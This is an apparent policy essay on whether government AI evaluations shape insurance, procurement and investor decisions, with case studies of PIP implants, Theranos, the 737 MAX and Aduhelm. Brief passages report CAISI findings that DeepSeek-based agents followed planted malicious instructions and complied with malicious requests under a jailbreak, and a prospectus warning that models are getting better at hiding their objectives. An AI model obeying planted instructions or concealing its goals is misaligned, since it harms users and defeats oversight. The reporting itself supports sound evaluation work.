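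The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, published its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. The standard sets requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack its agent with simulated requests. They repeat the tests at least every three months during the certificate's one-year term. Insurers use the results to help decide what to charge. ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, announced insurance of this kind in February 2026 after thousands of simulated attacks on its agents.

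Insurers have a reason to test carefully that the auditors in Gujarat lacked, because they pay when a bad agent passes. But an insurer whose policy caps its loss on a model at $50 million will test it only as carefully as a $50 million risk deserves, even if the public could lose billions.

Tests at the start of a policy also go out of date. An article by lawyers at Browne Jacobson, republished on the legal site Mondaq, suggests that continuous monitoring could substitute for loss history. The insurer would receive running data on the system's errors, how often staff override it and when the developer changes it. The lawyers think that customers without monitoring may face lower coverage limits, pay more of each loss themselves or get no policy. This is a forecast, and the article relies on the head of Raids AI, a monitoring company. Monitoring could also cause new disputes, since an insurer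 could refuse a claim because of a warning in the customer's own logs.

### Losses that arrive together

Testing or monitoring one customer's system cannot protect an insurer from a flaw in a model that many of its customers share. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 35 claims in a year is less than one in 1,000, so modest reserves are enough. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and the loss comes from a single flaw in it, the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $20 million a year, but few insurers could survive paying $1 billion in one year.

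Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But he worried about a single failure that hits every company using a model. A government evaluation could help because it examines the shared model rather than one customer's product. When UK AISI finds a jailbreak that works across many hacking requests, the flaw may exist wherever the model runs with those safeguards. An underwriter would need to know the details of the flaw, when it was repaired and roughly how many policyholders use that version.

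### Excluding AI, or not noticing it

Many insurers have avoided pricing AI risk. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it issued optional forms for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Form CG 40 47 excludes both bodily injury and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Form CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury, the subject of the best-known lawsuits. In one, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking at least $110 million from Google over an AI-written search summary that the company says described a nonexistent lawsuit against it.

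AI Central also reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked for permission to exclude AI from cover. Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could exclude a claim about a product that merely contains some AI. These filings are an imperfect guide to what insurers will do, because AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, and it says that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it will advise clients to leave any insurer that imposes them. Marsh has a financial reason to object, since brokers earn money by placing cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policy remedies for the gap in cover.

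Most insured AI risk sits in ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. Aon puts the share at more than 90 per cent. An AIUC report with co-authors at Anthropic and OpenAI gives the same figure and says insurers have largely left the risk unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The report also estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, 2,000 times Munich Re's limit. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The complaint is reasonable because AIUC sells both the insurance and the certificate, but it doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

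Insurers that exclude AI have no reason to test it, and those that cover it unknowingly don't test it either. So most insurers do no checking that a government evaluation could displace. If official results made insurers less sure that they should refuse to cover AI, some might start testing it.

### Whether official results reach underwriters

No published policy form or underwriting guide appears to cite CAISI or UK AISI. A second law-firm article on Mondaq lists the evidence that specialist insurers now want, which includes testing protocols, performance monitoring, audit trails, supplier controls and procedures for escalating problems. The customer or a tester chosen by the insurer supplies all of this. techUK adds that insurers look at what decisions a system makes and what safeguards surround it. CAISI's work is relevant to the safeguards, but it has been secret since June and concerns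 weapons and hacking more than business matters such as refunds. AIUC-1 does draw on government work by mapping its requirements to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, but that framework is a list of good practices and contains no test results for any model.

State regulators examine how insurers govern their own AI, for example when they set premiums. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes a set of questions that twelve states have been trying out for this purpose since March 2026. An insurer could answer every question well without ever having tested a model that it covers.

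Official findings could still affect insurance through the developer. Insurers commonly ask applicants for liability cover about known problems that might lead to a claim, and a developer that has just received a list of flaws from CAISI knows of some. The venture capitalist David Sacks made a related point about the White House safety pact of September 2026, saying that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the agreement to refuse cover to a company's directors. If insurers did this often, developers would have a reason to learn less about their models' flaws, like the drug company that runs fewer studies because it must publish the side effects.

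### How a security audit became a condition of sale

Many buyers of business software already judge suppliers they can't inspect by asking for a SOC 2 report, though no law requires one. In the report, an accounting firm describes how well the supplier protects its customers' data.

The SOC 2 report grew out of buyers' misunderstanding of an earlier standard. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued SAS 70 for auditors checking outside firms that handled a client's financial records, such as payroll processors. When companies began to rent software over the internet, suppliers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", and buyers took this as a sign of security, although the standard contained no security requirements. In 2011 the institute replaced it with separate reports. SOC 1 covers controls that affect clients' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers security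 and, if the supplier chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over several months.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOC 2, an independent security report, became effectively mandatory when large buyers required it from suppliers and the requirement spread down supply chains. If a report costs $50,000 and a typical contract brings in $40,000 of profit, a supplier would lose money by getting the report for one customer who requires it, but would come out ahead with two. Showing the same report to a third customer costs almost nothing and saves the supplier from answering another long questionnaire. As more suppliers get reports, buyers can more easily refuse those without one.

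Cyber Essentials shows that government ownership of a scheme doesn't by itself put pressure on suppliers to get certified, since only 15 per cent of its certificate holders require the certificate from their own suppliers. SOC 2 reports, which OpenAI and Anthropic both have, give buyers more information. A customer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the auditor's tests and the failures they found, whereas a Cyber Essentials certificate shows only a pass. But the supplier picks the auditor, pays the fee and largely decides which systems the report covers, and a clean report doesn't show whether an AI model gives correct answers.

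Papakonstantinou and colleagues also scored ten instruments for governing AI. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored "strong" for giving the market a usable signal, while NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, scored "none". The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and their paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, ends by proposing a new certificate. Their least self-interested point is that many buying decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand, and that a label will have little commercial effect unless it is written into procurement rules.

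### What AI buyers ask for

The American government does not require CAISI results from the companies that sell it AI. The White House budget office's December 2025 memo on buying language models tells agencies to obtain documents such as the model card and the supplier's acceptable-use policy, but it does not require a CAISI evaluation. Agencies do rely on another federal check, FedRAMP, which assesses the security of cloud services. Anthropic's version of Claude for government has FedRAMP's High level, so staff can use it for sensitive unclassified work, as FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reported in September 2025. FedRAMP covers the computers Claude runs on, but an agency could mistake it for an assessment of Claude itself, much as software buyers once misread SAS 70.

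Companies often start using AI before their procurement staff have reviewed it. Anthropic told investors in its share-offering document that people who use Claude on their own become advocates for it at work, and that its use then spreads to their team and eventually the whole organisation. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, which quotes the passage, also reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, bring in about a fifth of the company's revenue. Both can test a model themselves. An employee who likes Claude has also tested it informally, but only on their own work and rarely against attempts to steal data.

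Oliver Nixon, the research lead of a 2026 investor survey discussed below, argues in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that large companies' stricter purchasing requirements are making responsible AI a condition of sale. SOC 2 shows how that could happen. A government evaluation could become a condition of sale in the same way only if buyers could request and read the result, and at present even a developer with an excellent CAISI result may have nothing to show them.

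### Official verdicts on DeepSeek and Anthropic

Adverse verdicts are easier to find than favourable ones. They differ a good deal in how much they owe to testing.

| Official action | Stated reason | Did it rest on tests of the model? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices, early 2025 | User data could reach the Chinese state | No | Officials could not use the app at work |
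| CAISI's report on DeepSeek, September 2025 | Weaker security and lower scores than American models | Yes | No measured effect on buyers |
| Pentagon label on Anthropic, early 2026 | Opaque models and broken trust | No | The Pentagon moved most of its work elsewhere |
| Export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | National security | Tests reportedly counted for little | Anthropic switched the models off for everyone |

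DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, is the only company discussed here that received a detailed public test result. Australia, Taiwan, Texas and others barred its app from government devices within weeks of the company becoming famous in January 2025. Eight months later, CAISI reported that agents running on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

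A company that downloads DeepSeek and runs it on its own servers sends no data to China, so the reason for the bans hardly applies to it. CAISI's finding about planted instructions applies wherever the model runs, so a careful buyer should have learned more from CAISI's tests than from the bans.

It is unclear whether CAISI's report on Chinese models influenced buyers. Use of these models grew quickly through 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, openly downloadable Chinese models rose from about 1 per cent of use in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Much of this growth came before the report, and low prices would attract customers whatever it found. The report also scored the models on how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, and it came with a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick that relying on foreign AI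 was dangerous. Both gave readers who distrusted the source an excuse to discount the security findings.

The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label on Anthropic came from a dispute over terms of use. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow every lawful use of them, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then applied the label. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes a later court filing in which government lawyers called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk to national security". MLex's *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* reports that the government cited model opacity and a breakdown of trust. Testing could reduce opacity, but the government did not base the label on a test that Claude had failed.

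Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI while the label was in force and two lawsuits were pending. Outsiders could reasonably have been confused about the government's view of Claude, since one part of the government was treating Anthropic as a partner in national security testing while another was treating it as a threat.

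The courts have also disagreed about the label. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon says it has moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon was following an order, so the move is not evidence of what the buyers thought of Claude. The direct loss was small, because federal agencies provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The company's executives told a court in March that more than 100 business customers had raised concerns, but they were seeking an injunction and had an incentive to stress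 the damage. Anthropic's revenue still kept rising. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45 per cent in three months, and attributes the slower growth to stronger rivals and customers' dislike of some models and data rules. Growth might have been faster without the label.

The June restrictions affected customers much more directly. The Commerce Department imposed worldwide export limits on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers to ensure it complied, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department lifted the limits at the end of the month. "Heck yeah there’s regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune. The lesson for companies whose software had stopped working was to keep a second supplier ready, however well Fable performed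 in quality tests.

### China's filing numbers

Chinese developers display an official result because the rules require it. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration told providers of generative AI services to state the filed model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's page. More than 600 services had completed a filing by November 2025, so a filing number helps a buyer identify legal services but not choose among them.

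A company can display its number without advertising it as praise. When the agency began to register blockchain services in 2019, it warned that registration was not an endorsement of a company or its products and forbade anyone to use it for commercial purposes. Developers still announce their approvals. At the end of August 2023, Baidu, SenseTime and several others opened their chatbots to the public after the first round of clearances, and shares in Baidu and SenseTime rose that day. Investors had learned that the companies now had permission to sell something, which was valuable in itself, but they had learned very little about whether Baidu's chatbot was any good.

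### What venture investors say and do

The most cited survey on investors and responsible AI has 56 respondents. Reframe Venture, a network for venture capitalists, ran it between September 2025 and February 2026 with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute, two organisations that promote responsible investment and technology. Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, as did 83 per cent of those with more than five years' experience.

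They were much less confident that they could tell which companies those are. Only 14 per cent rated their own firm's assessment of AI risk as "good" and 27 per cent thought their firm had enough expertise, whereas 74 per cent felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general, according to Nixon's article in ImpactAlpha. According to UK Private Capital (2026), fewer than half include responsible AI in their due diligence, the checks an investor makes before putting in money. About 41 of the 56 said that responsible practice pays, but at most 27 check for it, so at least 14 believe it affects their returns and don't check.

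The survey is weak evidence because its sample was small and not random. Even if the 56 respondents had been chosen at random, a result of 73 per cent would be compatible with a true figure of about 60 to 83 per cent, and a result of 14 per cent with about 7 to 26. Reframe Venture asked readers of its newsletter to fill in the form, and hoped for 100 answers when it had 50. Investors who care about the subject are more likely to read such a newsletter and to reply. The organisers also offer a due-diligence tool and training, so they benefit from a finding that investors care but lack skills. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, UK Private Capital and ImpactAlpha all quote this survey, so one small sample can look like several studies.

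None of the headline figures concerns government evaluation. In principle these investors could well rely on it, since they are more like the families choosing a nursing home than the insurers with a crash laboratory. But many start-ups build products on another company's model. An investor would learn almost nothing from an official test of Claude about a young company that uses Claude to sort medical bills, and nobody in government tests the billing software.

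### Government testing in share-offering documents

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, describing its business and risks. Investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so companies word it more carefully than a blog post. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks.

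News reports about the document describe government mainly as a danger to the business. Mint's Reuters report lists the President's order, the Pentagon's label and the June export limits, along with Anthropic's warning that similar restrictions could return. Nolan reports a warning that the fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, adds the risks of selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in public purchasing. None of these reports mentions the company citing a CAISI or UK AISI result as reassurance. Reporters pick out the dramatic parts of a long document, so they could easily have missed a sentence about the testers.

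Anthropic's public page on voluntary commitments does name outside organisations that have tested its models, including UK AISI, CAISI and METR. A list of names carries little legal risk because it includes no claim about what the testers found.

In the prospectus, Anthropic promises to keep testing models before release but doesn't guarantee that its measures will work. It warns that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline", and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. An investor who took this seriously would also discount a favourable government test, since CAISI tests the same models. The company says that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes its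 warning that its insurance "may be insufficient". Insurers sell AI companies relatively small policies partly because a policy reassures investors that an outsider has examined the risk, but Anthropic's lawyers evidently did not want to rely on that reassurance.

OpenAI's equivalent document is still confidential. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that the company announced the filing in June 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a share offering in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business* lists dependence on Microsoft, a shortage of chips and lawsuits among the risks in an earlier document for private investors, and does not mention government testing. OpenAI called the document's wording standard.

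Analysts have started to ask about testing but have not said whose tests they would trust. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) set out what Anthropic's prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. In an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes told investors to look for disclosures on safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring.

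### Looking for a price reaction

The event studies of bank stress tests worked because the banks had listed shares and the Fed published its results on known dates. Neither condition held for Anthropic and OpenAI during the official actions of early 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, just before the Pentagon's label, and at $965 billion by June. Press estimates for the share offering were $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The Pentagon's political verdict didn't stop the valuation from rising, but revenue was growing so fast that the rise could have hidden a loss of several per cent.

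The share prices of listed companies with stakes in a developer are a poor substitute for the developer's own share price. A company worth $3 trillion that owned 15 per cent of Anthropic would have a stake worth about $145 billion at the June valuation. If an official finding cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the shareholder would lose $14.5 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of its own value. Its share price often moves more than that on an ordinary day.

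Researchers now have better ways to measure how investors react to official announcements. Anthropic has bonds rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and TheZvi cites prediction markets that implied a fall of about 4 per cent in the company's value on its third-quarter revenue. Researchers could follow both around the next announcement, although thin trading would make small moves hard to interpret. They would also need an announcement to study, and CAISI stopped publishing in June 2026. Investors have since learned of its results through leaks and developers' own documents, which seldom give a single date on which everyone found out.

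## Four cases in which people relied on, or set aside, an official approval

Courts and public inquiries collect evidence of who knew about an official approval, what they thought it covered and what they left unchecked because of it. Share prices and surveys rarely provide this evidence. Court or inquiry records exist for a breast implant, a blood test, an airliner and a drug. Buyers relied on the approval of the first three, while hospitals and insurers largely set aside the drug's approval.

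### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants with the CE mark that European law required. It chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as its notified body. TÜV audited PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking products, and reviewed the design file that PIP submitted. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They never tested an implant or looked at PIP's purchasing records.

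Surgeons and patients thought the mark applied to the implant itself. Years after the fraud came out, DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) still described the implants as products TÜV "had certified as safe".

A patient can't examine the gel inside a sealed implant. A surgeon could have sent one to a laboratory, but few had a reason to spend money checking a product that already had the mark. Surgeons in Marseille did see unusual numbers of ruptures and reported them to the French authorities. In 2000 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, inspected PIP's factory and published a letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The letter concerned a different PIP implant, filled with salt water, and European buyers seem to have taken no notice.

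In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Employees later testified that they had hidden the evidence before TÜV's visits, which was easy because they knew the dates. Several hundred thousand women had received the implants. A British government review in 2012 found them two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands. A French court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud. The company became insolvent, so women seeking compensation sued TÜV.

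French and German courts at first disagreed about whether TÜV should pay. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while every German court that had ruled by then found for TÜV, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a certifier.

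The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier owed them money. *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017), a commentary by two barristers, describes this as handing the question straight back to national courts. DW therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had cleared TÜV of responsibility.

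Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later. In 2020 the same court decided, in a claim by a health insurer, that a certifier could in principle be liable, and sent the case back to a lower court. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. By then the EU had adopted its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies.

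### Theranos's herpes test

On 2 July 2015 the FDA cleared one blood test from Theranos, a Californian company that promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The test detects antibodies to herpes simplex virus 1, a common cause of cold sores. Innolitics' *Theranos Herpes Simplex Virus-1 IgG Assay* (2015) reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which limits the test to prescription use in sexually active people and expectant mothers. Among 260 sexually active adults, it detected 95.1 per cent of the infections that an established test had found. The clearance also covered Theranos's machine and its small collection tubes, but only for this test.

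According to a civil complaint by the SEC (2018), Theranos offered more than 200 tests at the time, but its own machine had never run more than about 12 of them for patients. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment or sent them to outside laboratories.

The company's press release, Theranos (2015), presented the decision as "independent validation" of its finger-prick technology. Journalists went further, with Diagnostics World's *Theranos Gets FDA Approval for Platform, Test* (2015) describing the clearance of the platform as more important than that of the test. Healthcare Dive called the technology FDA-approved and, in the same sentence, repeated the company's claim that it could screen for hundreds of conditions. Within a week, Theranos announced a partnership with Capital BlueCross, a Pennsylvania health insurer. In a statement quoted in Business Insider's *Elizabeth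 Holmes' 'revolutionary' blood tests are coming to the East Coast*, Theranos's chief executive said the FDA's review had "affirmed what we already know", that the technology met the highest quality standards.

*Disruptive diagnostics firm Theranos gets boost from FDA* (Parloff, 2015) called the FDA clearance a strong endorsement of the company's methods but also quoted two doctors who were more cautious. R. Bruce Williams of the College of American Pathologists wrote that the college could not comment on technology it had not seen, and that any laboratory using a cleared test must validate it in its own setting. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, welcomed the clearance but still wanted Theranos to publish its data in scientific journals.

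The evidence that the clearance misled investors is weaker than accounts of Theranos usually suggest. The investors named in the criminal charges bought their shares in late 2013 and 2014, before the FDA's decision, and the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *USA v. Holmes* (2025), does not list the clearance among the false claims. However, the SEC alleges that the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, told investors that Theranos was seeking FDA approval voluntarily, although FDA officials had told the two executives that it was necessary. Volunteering for a demanding test suggests confidence in the product, and AI developers can send the same signal by joining CAISI's voluntary testing, whatever the tests find.

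The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) describes how private checks had already failed by then. The drug company Pfizer had examined a Theranos report years earlier and found it "not believable". Pfizer's opinion stayed private, and Holmes put Pfizer's logo on a favourable report that Theranos had written. One investor, Daniel Mosley, described that report as the most extensive evidence supplied about the technology's reliability. Holmes also presented Johns Hopkins as having evaluated the device, but it had relied on information from Theranos. Fortune (2016) reported that Partner Fund Management, an investment firm, invested $96.1 million after two months of due diligence. The firm sent Theranos two pages of questions and got false answers.

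The pharmacy chain Walgreens built an official check into its contract with Theranos. According to an SEC complaint that does not name Walgreens, the 2012 version allowed Theranos machines into stores only after regulators had approved them. Until then, stores would send samples to Theranos's own laboratories. This kept unapproved machines out of stores, but patients still got results from them.

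Theranos had stopped using its machine for patients by July 2015, the month of the clearance. In a letter that September, Theranos (2015) said it planned to bring the machines back after further clearances. By then the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, which also oversees laboratories, were making unannounced inspections. The Medicare agency concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. KQED's *Yet Another Partner Pulls Back From Theranos* reported that in late January 2016 Capital BlueCross said Theranos would stop drawing blood at the insurer's store, and Walgreens suspended the service in Palo Alto. Theranos then voided all 50,000 to 60,000 results that its machine had produced in 2014 and 2015.

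Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors, but Holmes's jury acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. The Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). The FDA decided in 2024 to start regulating tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but a federal judge struck the decision down in 2025, so the rule that had let Theranos sell unreviewed tests stayed in place.

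### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, so its review concentrated on what had changed. One change was MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off.

American law lets the FAA delegate checks to Boeing employees, who act for the regulator while Boeing pays them. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the MAX met its standards, according to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, and key FAA engineers did not know. "The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX" (2020), a House committee report, found that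 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, and it did not tell the FAA about the session. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

Airlines and foreign regulators took the FAA's certificate to mean that the FAA had examined the aircraft in depth. Under agreements between governments, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and other regulators validated the American certificate without repeating most of the work. This usually makes sense, because a country that buys 20 aircraft can't afford to certify each model from the beginning.

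In 2017 at least one customer, the Indonesian airline Lion Air, considered training its pilots in a MAX simulator. Boeing was telling airlines that a short computer course was enough, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. A Boeing pilot argued against Lion Air's idea in an email, pointing out that regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada, China and elsewhere had accepted the computer course. Lion Air dropped the idea. This is the clearest example in the four cases of an official approval displacing a private precaution, and it happened because the manufacturer cited the approval to its customer. Simulator training might not have saved the airline's passengers, since the simulators of the time did not reproduce an MCAS failure.

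A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model on 11 March and Europe on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to do so. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

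EASA then told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself and review safety-critical systems that Boeing had not changed. EASA's pilots also flew their own tests. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020, and EASA did so in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial MAX flights until January 2023. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over delegated work and requiring manufacturers to disclose critical details about flight-control systems. EASA also said it would be more closely involved in certifying later Boeing models because of the failure in the MAX's certification.

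### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, through its accelerated procedure, which allows approval based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aduhelm qualified because it removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains. The FDA had not established that the drug slowed patients' decline, and it ordered a further trial to find out. Biogen had stopped its two large trials in 2019 because they looked likely to fail. When it analysed the complete data, one trial showed a 22 per cent slower decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit.

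The drug's first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only early-stage patients. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Patient groups welcomed the drug as a breakthrough. Medicare, which normally pays for approved drugs that doctors administer, raised its monthly premium for 2022 partly in case it had to cover this one. An FDA approval therefore works much like the regulatory licence of a credit rating, because it brings payment as well as information.

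Outsiders already had the evidence they needed to disagree, because the FDA had published its reviewers' analyses, including a statistician's objections, before a public meeting of its outside advisers in November 2020. The advisers voted on whether the successful trial was adequate evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

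The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai, two large hospital systems, announced in July 2021 that they would not give patients the drug. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, left the drug off its list of medicines, and several private insurers refused to pay for it. One of their concerns was safety, because scans had shown brain swelling in about a third of trial patients on the high dose. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for drugs of this kind that had accelerated approval only in randomised trials. By law, Medicare had to consider whether treatment was "reasonable and necessary" for its patients, which is a different question from whether a drug may be sold.

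Medicare's officials said they had considered the evidence and not the cost, as the law requires. The cost still explains why so many people looked so closely at the evidence. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year per patient, so treating 500,000 people would have cost $28 billion annually. The buyer's rule predicts careful checking when that much money is at stake, because even an expensive review of the evidence costs far less.

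The Alzheimer's Association objected that Medicare was second-guessing the FDA and denying patients a drug that the responsible agency had approved. This is the best argument against duplicate checks, because good drugs reach patients late if every payer repeats the regulator's work. Medicare's rule partly addressed this objection by setting a lighter condition for drugs with full approval. When a similar drug, Leqembi, gained full approval in 2023 after a trial showed slower decline, Medicare paid for it if doctors entered patients in a registry.

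Aduhelm brought in about $3 million in 2021. Biogen halved the price, European regulators' advisers recommended refusal, and Biogen withdrew the drug in 2024. A December 2022 report by two House committees, "The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval", criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen during the review. That month Congress gave the FDA clearer power to require that follow-up trials be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

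### Comparing the four

| Case | Who did the testing | What outsiders could read | Who relied or checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | The maker, audited by a certifier it paid | Almost nothing | Surgeons and patients relied |
| Theranos | The maker, with FDA review | The evidence on one test out of more than 200 | A health insurer relied and pathologists reserved judgement |
| 737 MAX | Largely Boeing staff acting for the FAA | Little about MCAS | Airlines and foreign regulators relied until the crashes |
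| Aduhelm | The maker, with FDA review | Trial results, reviewers' objections and advisers' votes | Hospitals, insurers and Medicare checked |

All four approvals covered less than many people assumed. As the customer-accounts example showed, a buyer who misreads a narrow pass can end up worse off than with no official result, but a narrow approval doesn't always mislead. The FDA based its approval of Aduhelm on the drug's effect on plaque, not on patients' memories, and hospitals noticed because the agency had published the evidence and its own staff's doubts. The disagreement inside the FDA probably also helped by showing outsiders where to look and giving hospitals respectable grounds for refusing the drug.

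Public evidence was not enough in the Theranos case. The FDA's summary was public on the day of the clearance, and anyone who read it could see that it concerned one herpes test. Capital BlueCross, a payer, endorsed the technology anyway. It presumably employed people who could have read the summary, but it was about to offer the service in its own stores and had little reason to look for problems. Theranos's herpes test cost $9.07, whereas Medicare stood to lose billions on Biogen's drug and had no partnership with the company to protect. A payer's experts therefore seem to help most when the payer has a lot of money at stake and no interest in the product's success.

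Foreign regulators were limited in a similar way. They employed engineers who could question MCAS, but the validation agreements gave them good reason to work on other things until people died. Their expertise did make the recovery faster, since they could start their own review within weeks, which a PIP patient could never have done.

In the PIP and MAX cases, buyers relied on approvals based on delegated testing, mostly because they couldn't see how much of the work the maker had done. Delegation alone doesn't explain the pattern, since drug companies also run their own trials, as Biogen did for Aduhelm. But the FDA gets each patient's data and can reanalyse them, and it published its Aduhelm analyses. TÜV never examined an implant, and the FAA's engineers did not have a current description of MCAS.

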